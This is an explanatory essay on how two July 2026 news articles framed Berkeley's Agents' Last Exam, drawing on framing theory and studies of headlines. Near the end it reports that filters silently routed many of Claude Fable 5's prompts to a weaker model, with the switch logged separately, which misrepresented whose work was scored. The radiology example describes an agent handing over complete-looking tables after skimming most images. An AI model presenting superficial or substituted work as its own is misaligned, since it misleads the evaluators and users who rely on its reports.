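# How the press reported Berkeley's Agents' Last Exam as AI failing at jobs

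## The exam, the two outlets and what framing means

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests how well AI systems carry out professional work on a computer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in June 2026, and in July two news outlets reported the results to readers outside the field. The College Fix published *‘Far from human level’*, whose headline continued "AI models score below 25% on job tasks", on 20 July. PYMNTS published *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* four days later. Someone who saw only the headlines would probably conclude that AI had tried to do people's jobs and had mostly failed. Whether the exam shows that depends largely on what it counts as a task and as a failure. Readers would also need to know which humans "human level" refers to, and what those humans were doing.

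### Agents, harnesses and configurations

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models consist of exam questions, but ALE tests agents. An agent is an AI model that acts on a computer over many steps. It reads the state of the machine (a screenshot, a command's output or a file's contents), chooses an action such as a mouse click or a typed command, checks the result, and repeats this until it decides the work is finished.

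To do this, a model needs a harness, which is a program that gives it tools, runs its loop of actions and condenses the record of earlier steps when it grows too long for the model to read. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor are all harnesses. A configuration is one pairing of a harness with a model, so the model GPT-5.5 in Codex and the same model in Cursor are two configurations.

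Every ALE score is for a configuration of model and harness, not for "AI" or a model alone. The choice of harness affects the score, but less than the choice of model. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in the same harness, and the share of tasks passed varied by 16.8 percentage points. When they tested GPT-5.5 in five harnesses, the share varied by 4.9 points.

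### How the researchers built the exam

Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence led the project, under the postdoctoral researcher Yiyou Sun and the professor Dawn Song. More than 250 experts from industry and research helped develop it (more than 300 practitioners, according to one passage of the paper). The Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute and the companies Snorkel AI and UniPat AI gave money and credits. Sun and colleagues write that AI systems do very well on many benchmarks, yet in many professions these gains have not led to economically meaningful use. They blame the benchmarks, which they say seldom measure performance on real and valuable work.

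The researchers chose which work to include using the US government's occupational classification, which lists 867 detailed occupations, and O*NET, a linked database that describes the tasks and tools of each one. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the O*NET entries for work that needs expertise, whose main product a person can make at a computer, and that produces something a grader can check objectively. This left 117 occupation codes. The researchers sorted the work in them into 51 fields and added four newer ones that the classification does not yet cover, making 55. These are fields of computer work rather than occupations, since one occupation can include work in several fields.

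The exam covers a broad range of work within fairly tight limits. It excludes manual work and desk work that leaves no file to grade, such as calming an angry client. Even a perfect score would leave most of the 867 occupations untested.

For the tasks, the researchers asked experts to upload projects they had already completed, which had typically taken them days or weeks, along with the input files, the software, the expected output and a way to judge it. Reviewers then accepted each proposal or sent it back for revision. Engineers rebuilt the accepted projects on virtual machines (simulated computers) and wrote the code to score them. Finally, reviewers checked that the expert's answer was correct and that the scoring was neither impossibly strict nor too lax.

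PYMNTS therefore has a sound basis for using the word "real", although the conversion changes the work somewhat. The agent works only from a written brief, whereas a professional on the original project could presumably have asked a client or colleague questions.

The October version of the paper counts 1,490 task instances. Many are variants of one another: a single manufacturing workflow, for instance, supplies 18 different workpieces to machine. The main results come from a public set of roughly 150 tasks, which the researchers divide into three tiers:

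- Near-Term (67 tasks) holds work that current agents can partly complete.
- Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) includes at least one task from each of the 55 fields.
- Last-Exam (38 tasks) holds the hardest work, on which most agents pass nothing.

The researchers describe the first and last tiers by what present agents can do, so a pass rate near zero on the Last-Exam tier seems to result partly from where they set its boundary. The public set is also harder than the whole collection, because it contains the entire Last-Exam tier and the unreleased tasks tend to be easier. When Sun and colleagues ran one configuration on all the tasks, it passed a larger share than it had on the public set.

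A scoring program grades the files that the agent leaves in an output folder. It compares them with reference files that the agent cannot see, or tests them against set criteria. For 93.2% of the released workflows, this program is ordinary code. The others, mostly creative or visual work, rely on an AI model, which typically answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

In one radiology task, for example, the agent receives nine chest X-rays. On each, two human readers have each drawn a box around a suspected atelectasis, a collapsed area of lung. The agent has to open every image in the viewing program MicroDicom, decide which reader's box is better, and fill in three tables: the chosen boxes, a log of the decisions and a final impression of each case. It earns credit for a box only if it picks the right reader and the area shared by the chosen box and the reference box is at least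 half of the total area they cover together.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, delivered all three tables for all nine cases and scored 0.33 out of 1. It examined only a few of the images in detail and relied on coordinates and rules of thumb for the later ones. A supervisor would be right to reject this work. But the task is quality control on a research dataset, which is a small part of what radiologists do. An agent's score on it is weak evidence of whether the agent can read a patient's scan, and even weaker evidence of whether it can do a radiologist's job.

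### The College Fix and PYMNTS

The College Fix is a news website about American higher education. The nonprofit Student Free Press Association publishes it and uses it to train college-aged writers who commit themselves to "the principles of a free society" (*About the Fix*). The site is openly conservative. In one fundraising appeal, it asked for help developing "young, conservative minds". In another, it addressed readers who feel that "secular-progressive ideologues" have taken over education and the media (The College Fix, 2022). According to the 2022 appeal, the site had three and a half editors, who worked with dozens of student reporters paid by the article.

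Contributions made up 95.6% of the association's $1.15 million in revenue for the year ending in June 2025, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Student Free Press Association*. The association does not name its donors, but InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, traced grants from 2018 and 2019 to the Searle Freedom Trust, Donors Trust and the Charles Koch Foundation.

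This seems to have had little influence on the report on ALE. A Berkeley study is ordinary material for a site that covers universities, the article makes no partisan argument, and the outlet interviewed Sun.

PYMNTS writes for business readers. Its *About Us* says it dates from 2009, belongs to What's Next Media & Analytics, and covers payments and the technology behind them for "decision-makers". It earns money by selling companies access to those readers. *Business research and proprietary data tailored for you* offers sponsors articles, e-books, video segments, joint research reports, display advertising and events, and promises them an audience of senior executives and "valuable leads". The ALE article is part of this business, since readers who want the full text must fill in a form and agree that PYMNTS may share their information with a sponsor.

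The PYMNTS article reflects its audience, since it advises companies on where to use agents and cites PYMNTS's own research on finance chiefs. A commercial motive for the headline is harder to see, because a sponsor selling AI products would be unlikely to want the word "fail" in it.

### What a frame is

Both articles rest on a real study and real figures, so checking only the numbers would miss part of what the coverage did. Communication scholars call that part framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular reading of the matter. By salient, Entman meant more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. A writer can make a fact more salient through its placement, by repeating it, or by tying it to something the audience already recognises.

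In Entman's account, a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. The standard example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them guilty of atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four elements, and a headline rarely has room for them. "AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks" presents a problem, and the verb "fail" comes close to a judgment. Any cause or remedy has to come from the article itself.

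What a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first program would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With the choice described this way, 72% chose the first program. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first program, only 22% chose it.

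The ALE headlines could be reversed in a similar way. An agent that passes about one task in four fails about three in four, and an editor can report either figure. PYMNTS reported both, with the failures in the headline and the completed tasks in the first sentence. A headline saying that AI agents now finish a quarter of experts' projects unaided would have rested on much the same figures but would surely have left a different impression.

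An article can frame a story without stating anything false, and its writer may not intend the frame. Entman points out that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a dominant frame. A frame in a text also does not guarantee any effect on the audience, since people bring their own ideas to what they read. Analysing the two articles can show what they emphasised and whether the exam supports it, but finding out what their readers came away believing would take a survey.

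### The order of events

The dates matter because the exam, the models and the paper all changed within a few months.

- 5 June 2026: Sun and colleagues submit the first version of the paper.
- 9 and 11 June: the researchers announce the exam in online posts.
- 30 June: Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026) recounts a talk on the exam by Sun and Xinyang Han.
- 9 July: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and features ALE in the announcement.
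- 15 July: Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the Berkeley center's newsletter, reports the new model's result.
- 20 July: The College Fix publishes its article.
- 24 July: PYMNTS publishes its article.
- 27 October: Sun and colleagues post the fourth version of the paper.

Both articles appeared more than six weeks after the paper. By then GPT-5.6 had beaten the top score each reported, but neither article mentions it. The paper was also still changing. PYMNTS reports 59 tasks in the easiest tier, while the October version has 67.

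## What the two July articles said

Both outlets reported on the same exam and led with nearly the same number. The College Fix then discussed the future of jobs and AI policy, while PYMNTS used the result to advise companies.

### The College Fix

In a "Key Takeaways" box beneath its "far from human level" headline, The College Fix repeats the score of below 25%, adds that the models averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks, and reports that researchers expect AI to automate more and more routine jobs. Readers who took the headline to mean that AI cannot do people's jobs learn a few lines later that it may soon do some of them.

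The body of the article repeats the score and explains that the Berkeley team wanted to find out whether AI is "job-ready". It then quotes the researchers, including the phrase used in the headline. The quotation begins more favourably, with "Today's agents can solve a meaningful fraction of professional tasks." The researchers then add that agents remain far from human-level performance on the hardest tasks, which demand sustained reasoning, deep expertise and reliable work over long periods. The College Fix printed both sentences, but its headline puts a judgment about the hardest tasks beside a score for the whole test.

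The box gives an average of 2.6% on the hardest tasks, while a second quotation gives 0% for every leading agent. The College Fix does not explain the difference.

The most useful part of the article is its interview with Sun, who was surprised that the models "still lack practical experience when it comes to execution-heavy workflows". They have trouble choosing a method for a task and changing it when it fails. Sun thought it was too early to judge how fast AI is progressing, but expected many of the current limits "to improve substantially over time" as researchers and developers work on them.

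Sun also said that which jobs AI affects first is likely to depend less on the industry than on how repetitive the work is. Sun's reasoning was that repetitive work produces a lot of data that developers can easily collect, check and use for training, so AI systems learn it sooner. Sun therefore expected occupations made up mostly of routine procedures to face disruption first, "even if current pass rates remain relatively low", and occupations that depend on decisions to face it later.

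The article offers no data for this forecast, but the forecast affects how one should read the headline. ALE consists of work that needs expertise, so a low score on it is weak evidence about how safe routine jobs are, and the study's leader evidently did not treat it as reassuring.

The College Fix then quotes Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, who goes much further than Sun. Hornberger granted that AI may not be able to replace humans completely yet, but said the technology is "trending towards a fully automated workforce". Hornberger also said that "AI is better at coding than virtually all humans", which is close to the opposite of the headline. The College Fix introduces these remarks with "similarly", although Sun had just said that some kinds of work would resist automation for longer and had declined to say how quickly things were moving.

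Readers learn only that Hornberger is a spokesperson for the Alliance. Hornberger, the group's communications director, has a background in political organizing and campaigns, according to *Peyton Hornberger*, a profile by the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering at George Mason University. The Alliance is a nonprofit that aims to educate policymakers and the public about advanced AI, according to *Brendan Steinhauser*, the Washington Examiner's author page for the group's chief executive. The Wikipedia article *Alliance for Secure AI* describes Steinhauser as a political strategist who was an early organizer in the conservative Tea Party movement and ran campaigns for several members of Congress. In March 2026 the group launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job cuts in which AI was a stated factor. The count had passed 127,000 by April.

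The Alliance for Secure AI is an advocacy group that had public positions on both AI and jobs before ALE came out. In *Our Priorities*, the group also complains that no consistent requirements exist for testing advanced AI, and calls for baseline standards before and after a model's release. Hornberger made similar requests in The College Fix, calling for independent evaluations, safety testing before deployment, and openness with the public about what the models can do. Hornberger added that without a standard benchmark, policymakers have trouble judging the results that companies report about their own models.

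Hornberger could still be right, and a university-led exam such as ALE is arguably an example of the independent testing the Alliance wants. But ALE measures whether an agent completes a piece of work, while a safety test would measure whether it does something harmful, so a low pass rate on ALE is no particular reason to demand safety tests. The proposal makes more sense if AI systems are, as Hornberger describes them, already very capable and improving.

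The article ends by noting that OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer requests for comment.

### PYMNTS

After giving the score, PYMNTS moves straight to employment. It writes that the findings "test a bold prediction" that AI agents will replace human workers in most knowledge jobs within one to two years. It supports this by quoting Sun, who had told another website, FrontierNews.ai, about predictions that agents "will surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027". Sun said the team had created the exam to verify this claim.

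Sun spoke of AI surpassing people, while PYMNTS wrote of AI replacing them. Either can happen without the other. A firm might keep an accountant whom software outperforms, because someone has to be responsible for the accounts, or it might replace a translator with software that does a worse job for much less money.

PYMNTS went further in the short description it wrote for search engines, which can display such text under a link. The description said "AI agents were supposed to be taking over jobs by now" and added that Berkeley had tested this promise against real work and "it didn't hold up". The article contains no such verdict. It does not return to the prediction after its opening paragraph, and the period Sun mentioned had well over a year left.

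The registration form comes directly after that opening paragraph. Readers who don't fill it in presumably see the headline, the score and the prediction about replacement, but none of what PYMNTS says about the kinds of work that agents do better or worse.

The rest of the PYMNTS article describes the exam more fully than The College Fix does. It gives examples of the work (a legal filing, a financial model, a manufacturing part) and explains that agents got no partial credit. It reports that the best configuration, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 26.2% of tasks overall and 8.6% on the hardest tier, where Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none. One run used $630 of computing and 763 million tokens, the small units in which models process text, and succeeded on only 2.9% of tasks. PYMNTS concludes from this, crediting the researchers, that more money and computing power do not reliably make an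 agent better at such work.

The middle of the PYMNTS article argues, in the words of its subheading, that "Agents Handle Simpler Tasks Well but Struggle With Long, Multi-Step Work". The figures fit the claim about long work, but the claim about simpler tasks is harder to defend. PYMNTS's evidence for it is the exam's easiest tier, where the top performers passed roughly 30% of tasks and even the best configuration, at 42.4%, failed more than half. These tasks also aren't simple in the ordinary sense, since they too came from experts' completed projects.

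PYMNTS illustrates the contrast with an agent that answers a single finance question correctly, then fails to carry the answer through data gathering, checking and a final report. The example is a plausible description of what goes wrong, but it is hypothetical, and ALE has no separate score for stand-alone questions.

PYMNTS draws on this contrast to advise companies to give agents narrow, well-defined tasks and restructure jobs so that employees can concentrate on work that calls for judgment and accountability. It presents the 26.2% figure as a useful signal of where agents can be put to work today, but a single overall pass rate does not show which tasks an agent passed. A company would learn more from results for its own field, and still more from trying the agent on its own work. The advice may still be sound. It agrees with what Sun told The College Fix about repetitive work, and that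 reasoning supports it better than the pass rate does.

PYMNTS closes with figures from its research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, on chief financial officers (CFOs). More than 8 in 10 CFOs at large companies use AI for accounts payable (paying suppliers' bills) or are seriously considering it. Close to 7% of US CFOs use agents in daily operations, and another 5% are testing them. According to PYMNTS, these early uses are mostly structured, repeatable tasks with clear rules, and the pattern "mirrors" the exam.

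The two figures are only loosely comparable. The figure of 8 in 10 covers AI of any kind and combines companies that use it with companies that are only considering it, while the 7% figure is about agents. Low adoption of agents could have many causes, including cost, caution and the time large companies take to change their systems. The article does not give the number of finance chiefs PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed or the questions it asked them. The figures measure what finance departments have bought or plan to buy, which is relevant to PYMNTS's readers but is weak evidence of how well agents work.

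### Two frames for one exam

Entman's four parts of a frame, set side by side, show how far the articles diverge.

| Part of the frame | The College Fix | PYMNTS |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI does poorly on professional work; later, AI threatens jobs and policymakers know too little about it | Agents cannot reliably finish long projects, despite predictions that they will replace workers |
| Cause | Models lack practical experience and choose or change methods badly | Agents lose track over many steps and miss their own mistakes |
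| Judgment | Mild in the outlet's own words; Hornberger speaks of public fear | Agents "fail", and AI "can't be trusted with" some work |
| Remedy | Independent evaluation, safety testing and transparency | Narrow tasks for agents, and jobs redesigned around them |

The headline and first half of The College Fix's article are about AI that is too weak, while the second half is largely about AI that may become too strong. Its remedy, action by lawmakers, addresses the second problem. Someone who read only the first few paragraphs would find no reason for lawmakers to act, and perhaps a reason for them to relax. PYMNTS discusses one problem throughout, so its remedy follows more naturally. That remedy also suits an audience of executives, who can redesign a job but cannot set national testing standards.

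The College Fix did more of its own reporting than PYMNTS. It interviewed Sun, found an outside source and asked two AI companies for comment. PYMNTS quotes only Sun, and takes the quotation from another website. Neither article quotes an outside specialist in AI testing on whether the exam is a good one, or a lawyer, engineer or accountant on how much of the job such tasks represent. Neither gives a human score on the same tasks, although The College Fix's headline compares AI with humans.

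Both articles also leave out what the wrong answers look like. UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026) reproduces parts of a June report in the Daily Californian, Berkeley's student newspaper. That report's headline already included "below 25". In the report, Benjamin Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who collaborated on the exam, says, "My bigger concern is not the pass rate but the way agents fail." He says agents often give an answer that looks plausible but is subtly wrong, which in science is worse than no answer because someone may build on it.

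That would have been especially valuable to PYMNTS's readers. A company can still gain from an agent that fails three times in four if the failures are obvious, because it can throw the bad work away. But if the failures look like successes, an employee has to check everything, which may cost more than the agent saves. PYMNTS mentions that agents miss their own mistakes, but not that people may miss them too.

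The Daily Californian also quoted Zhenglu Li, another collaborator, who attributed the low pass rates to a shortage of people from different disciplines helping to train AI models. Neither July article mentions this explanation. If Li is right, AI companies could raise the pass rates by hiring more specialists.

### What headlines do to readers

Most people who came across the two stories probably missed much of this detail. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on teaching people to recognise clickbait, cites an estimate that only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites estimates that nobody clicked on 59% of the links people shared on Twitter, and that people forwarded roughly 75% of news links on Facebook without opening them. These figures describe news in general, and the audiences of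 The College Fix and PYMNTS may behave differently.

No study appears to have tested these two headlines on readers, so the evidence on whether reading an article corrects its headline has to come from experiments with other stories.

The best-known experiments, by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), are reported in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*. They tested headlines that are accurate but stress a secondary point. In the first experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories, such as one about burglary rates that had risen slightly in the short term but fallen more substantially over the long term. Half saw a headline about the main trend ("Downward Trend in Burglary Rate"), and half saw one about the brief rise ("Number of Burglaries Going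 Up"). In a quiz afterwards, students who saw the fitting headline scored 58% on average, and those who saw the misleading one scored 46%.

Misleading headlines on factual articles mainly harmed students' memory of what they had read. According to an account that StatsChat (2014) quotes, the students still drew sound inferences from these articles, apparently because they noticed the mismatch and allowed for it. With opinion pieces, the headline did not affect what students remembered, but a misleading one, such as one suggesting that genetically modified food is dangerous, led them to worse inferences.

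In a second experiment, 47 students read stories that each came with a photograph of someone involved in a crime. When the headline was about the perpetrator, students rated a pictured victim less favourably, even though the headline did not refer to the victim. Ecker and colleagues conclude that a headline biases how people interpret what follows, and that people then find it hard to update their first understanding.

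The College Fix's article somewhat resembles the burglary stories, because its headline covers only one side of a mixed report. On this evidence, its readers would probably remember the low score better than Sun's expectation that the limits will shrink, though they might still reason sensibly about both. PYMNTS's headline fits its article better, since most of the article is about what agents fail to do.

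A larger study points the same way. In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo and colleagues randomly assigned 629 American adults to see one of three headlines for a story about white wine and skin cancer. One headline was accurate, one was a question, and one was exaggerated ("White wine has a scary link to skin cancer"). Some participants saw only the headline, while others read the full article. All then answered three questions about what the article contained. With the accurate headline, people who read the article got 0.73 more answers right on average than people who saw only the headline. With the exaggerated headline, reading the article made almost no difference to the number of correct answers, raising it by only 0.01.

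The effect was small. On a second set of questions, which asked people to apply the information to a new case, those who read the full article did about as well with a clickbait headline as with the accurate one. In a follow-up with 1,674 people and three kinds of news, people again learned most from the full article with an accurate headline. Both ALE headlines are much more restrained than the one about wine, so they are unlikely to have as strong an effect.

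Newer work gives some reason to doubt that a single negative word such as "fail" has much effect on readers. In *Framing the News*, Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026) gave 116 American college students the same short article on censorship under a positive, neutral or negative headline. The negative headline included the phrase "potential slaughter of rights". The students' interest in the article, their willingness to share it and their ratings of its bias and informativeness did not differ significantly between headlines. In a second study, with 143 students from the same university and 191 recruited online, whether the headline matched the article affected comprehension in only one of the samples. Studies of this size could easily miss a small effect, but they should have detected a large one.

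Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, reports five experiments in China in which headlines opened with words such as "Shocking!". People believed these headlines less than plain ones at first, but their belief had recovered when the researchers asked again weeks later. Neither outlet used such an opener, so readers of the ALE stories had no similar cue to doubt them.

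A headline can also influence what people search for next. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) had participants enter a search, choose among headlines with a particular frame, and then search again. Follow-up searches were more concrete after headlines about a specific event than after headlines about a general theme. After headlines that stressed conflict or strategy, searches moved away from what the person had chosen before. These effects were modest and faded.

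The grammar of the ALE headlines may also affect how broadly people read them. "AI agents fail" and "AI models score" describe a whole category, although the researchers tested particular configurations at a particular time. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults real headlines of this form, such as one saying that a therapy helps teenagers, along with versions that used the past tense or the word "some". People guessed that the treatment would work for 54% of the group when they read the original wording and 50% when they read "some". The past tense made no significant difference. These headlines were about health benefits, so the result may not carry over to failures by machines. If it does, changing "fail" to "failed" would have done little to narrow how people read the PYMNTS headline. PYMNTS would have had to state the limit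 outright, for example by naming the agents that Berkeley tested.

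## How the researchers announced the results

Much of the wording in the July articles came from online posts that the researchers and their partners had published about six weeks earlier, in June, to introduce the exam. The posts were written for a wider audience than the paper and emphasized jobs more. The two outlets also made some changes of their own.

### From benchmarks to predictions

In the paper's abstract and introduction, Sun and colleagues present the problem mainly as one of measurement. They write that AI systems have beaten one celebrated benchmark after another, but that the effect on economic output has been "surprisingly muted". They argue that developers improve whatever the popular benchmarks measure, and that fields such as law, finance and manufacturing had no comparable test. They hope ALE will do for those fields what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,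 did for image recognition. By this reasoning, a low score is a starting point that gives developers something to work on.

In the introduction, the researchers contrast ALE with Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench but less than 50% even on ALE's easiest tier. Neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions a forecast about jobs.

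Sun's post of 9 June contrasted the exam with forecasts that agents would outperform humans at almost all jobs by 2026–2027. Snorkel AI, which works on data and evaluation for AI models, made the same contrast in a page it published that day. It wrote that the researchers had built ALE to test the forecasts, and it called the results "a reality check".

The posts were therefore about whether AI had lived up to predictions, while the paper was about whether benchmarks measure useful work. Both questions are reasonable, but the first gives journalists a ready-made story in which a test seems to refute a bold claim. PYMNTS opened its article with that story. It seems to have added the word "replace" itself, since Sun and Snorkel AI wrote only about agents outperforming people.

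Neither PYMNTS nor Snorkel AI's page names anyone who made the forecast. But in their talk to Snorkel AI's reading group, Sun and Han said Anthropic's chief had predicted that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything "shortly after 2027". That date is later than those in Sun's post, and the speaker did not endorse it, saying, "Whether or not you trust that timeline, expectations have shifted." Snorkel AI published the transcript on 30 June. PYMNTS published its article more than three weeks later, with the earlier dates and without the reservation.

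Dawn Song's thread of 11 June was more balanced than the "reality check". Song wrote that useful agents had arrived but "truly job-ready agents" had not, so an editor could have based a headline on either claim.

The exam's name probably encouraged the harsher readings. The researchers adapted the name from Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of very hard academic questions. One of the speakers in the June talk regretted the choice and said "Agent's First Exam" would have been better, because the exam was a first genuine attempt to test the work that experts do.

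In the paper, Sun and colleagues give "last" two meanings: the tasks lie at the limit of what current systems can do, and an agent that passes has shown that it is ready for sustained work in the profession. The second meaning makes ALE sound like a bar exam, which people must pass before they can practise law. Snorkel AI's page states that "Nobody is close to passing", but neither the page nor the paper's explanation of the name gives a pass mark, which a bar exam has.

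### Where "far from human level" came from

The College Fix attributes its main quotation to the study ("it states"), but the sentences come almost word for word from Song's thread. They do not appear in the abstract or introduction of the paper's current version. The College Fix has "However" where Song wrote "But", and "that require" where Song wrote "the ones requiring". These differences don't affect the meaning. They may be the outlet's edits or come from a slightly different version of the announcement.

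Other phrases in the article also seem to come from announcements. The College Fix again cites the study when it says the exam was meant to show whether AI is "job-ready", but that was Song's term. It quotes "more than 1,500 expert-sourced tasks spanning 55 occupations", whereas the paper counts 1,490 task instances and calls the 55 categories subfields. Its statement that every leading agent scored 0% on the hardest tier also matches Song's thread, but the paper's introduction says that most mainstream agents score near zero on that tier and the best configuration scores "under 10%".

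Introducing a quote from Song's post with "the study states" is a problem because readers will probably assume that the words were checked and revised as a paper would be, and that the paper contains the evidence for them. Quoting a researcher's post is normal, and Song was one of the project's two leaders.

The closest phrase in Sun and colleagues' abstract to "far from human-level performance" is that the hardest tier "remains far from saturated", which is a different claim. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. The scores alone are enough to check that claim, but checking "far from human-level performance" also requires knowing how people score on the same tasks.

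Song and The College Fix share responsibility for the headline. Song introduced the comparison with humans but limited it to the hardest tasks, and The College Fix left that limit out of its headline.

### Snorkel AI's part in the exam

Snorkel AI helped build and fund the exam. The paper lists Amanda Dsouza and co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen, both from the company, in the team that organised and carried out the project. The company also supported ALE through a grants program for open benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* acknowledges the company's "funding support and contributions", and the June page also discloses them.

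The company has an interest in how people read the results because evaluation is part of its business. It describes real-world evaluation as "the bottleneck for trustworthy AI agents". A new benchmark is also more useful when systems do badly on it, because low scores leave room to measure improvement. The June page also appealed for contributors. It offered experts co-authorship of the paper and a share of more than $100,000 in awards, and invited them to see how agents would handle their own work.

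This is a reason to treat "reality check" as a partner's description of its own project, but not to distrust the scores, which mostly come from code that compares an agent's files with a reference.

On the same page, Snorkel AI gives the clearest warning against overreading the exam. It describes ALE as a technical instrument that measures whether agents complete tasks, "not a direct labor-market forecast", and adds that the exam tracks capability, not economic outcomes. Neither July article includes such a warning, which would have been especially useful in the PYMNTS article because it opens with a prediction about employment. But a few lines earlier, Snorkel AI itself predicts an economic outcome, saying that the day agents saturate ALE is the day they can "genuinely power real industries".

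The page's title, which asks whether AI agents can "actually do real jobs", may also help explain why PYMNTS's headline refers to "Real Job Tasks". The headline is more accurate, since ALE tests pieces of work and not whole jobs.

### The story in June

The Daily Californian had covered the exam by 19 June, when the UCLA Faculty Association reproduced part of its report. The report's headline and opening are similar to those of The College Fix's article, and both refer to a test of AI "capabilities in more than 50 industries". The College Fix may have drawn on The Daily Californian, or both may have used the same announcement.

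The Daily Californian wrongly said that pass rates measure the runs in which an agent gets "a perfect score across all tasks". Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-5.5 got the entire exam right in 24% of its attempts. It actually earned full credit on 24% of the tasks. The College Fix did not explain the pass rate.

Some of the June coverage was harsher than anything in July. Antipov (2026) wrote on the Russian site SecurityLab, in *Учёные создали тест из 1490 рабочих задач для ИИ* ("Scientists created a test of 1,490 work tasks for AI"), that the results showed how far AI developers' marketing promises were from reality. The article does not quote any of these promises, so readers cannot compare them with the results.

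The line beneath Antipov's headline said that automation had stumbled on "simple everyday tasks". The article describes building 3D models in engineering software, analysing brain scans and compositing visual effects, which are neither simple nor everyday for most people. But unlike the July articles, it explains that ordinary code does most of the scoring, that the researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and that they publish separate results for tasks that need paid software.

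Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* focused on one celebrated model's poor result and treated the future of work as secondary. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, and the model had come first in Agent Arena, another ranking of agents. Machine Heart contrasted that success with the zero.

### A win for GPT-5.5, and a complaint about Fable 5

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, treated the result as a win for GPT-5.5. This was a fair reading of the ranking, in which Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% and Claude Code with Fable 5 scored 22.0%. The lead was small, about three tasks out of roughly 150. Newspapers presented the same figures as a poor result for AI.

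Some readers called the exam misleading. The scores for Fable 5 did give grounds for caution, because the model had not done all the work credited to it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic had put filters in front of Fable 5 to screen each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Claude Code, the filters sent flagged prompts to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would not have noticed it.

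On ALE this affected about 35% of the tasks, many of them ordinary science questions. The evaluators responded by publishing separate results. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5. That difference is too small to show that either model is better.

On 12 June, the day after Song's thread, Huang (2026), one of the paper's core contributors, invited readers of a personal website to see "how we confirm the downgrade of Claude Fable 5". This answered one possible objection to the ranking, but not broader doubts about whether the tasks represent people's jobs.

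The switching hardly affects The College Fix's headline, since Fable 5 stayed below 25% on either count. It matters more for the sentence in Song's thread that singles out Fable 5 for scoring 0% on the hardest tier. If the filters also diverted some of those tasks to Opus 4.8, that model was responsible for some of the failures.

By mid-July the researchers were presenting the exam differently. Berkeley RDI titled the main item in its 15 July newsletter "GPT-5.6's Agents' Last Exam Progress" and noted that OpenAI had used ALE as its main external benchmark for the new model. Sun and Han had described this cycle in their talk, saying that AI companies adopt a good benchmark, collect training data to do better on it, and announce a record. The College Fix and PYMNTS kept to the early June message.

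### Exaggeration in press releases

Research on health news suggests that news stories commonly repeat the emphasis of an announcement. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014), a study in the medical journal BMJ, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories on the same research. The study counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, making a stronger claim about cause and effect, or applying results from animals to humans.

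| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were thus far more likely to exaggerate when the university had already done so. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But the most obvious explanation for much of the pattern is that reporters who work mainly from a press release pass on whatever is in it.

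Health news is only a partial guide to the coverage of ALE. When the universities' releases exaggerated, they overstated a study's findings, which made the research look more useful or important. Song's sentence about the hardest tasks did not overstate the scores, which were close to zero, but it added a comparison with humans. The three types of exaggeration don't fit ALE neatly either. Still, generalizing from a set of tasks to whole jobs is a little like generalizing from mice to people, because in both cases the researchers tested one thing and readers care about another.

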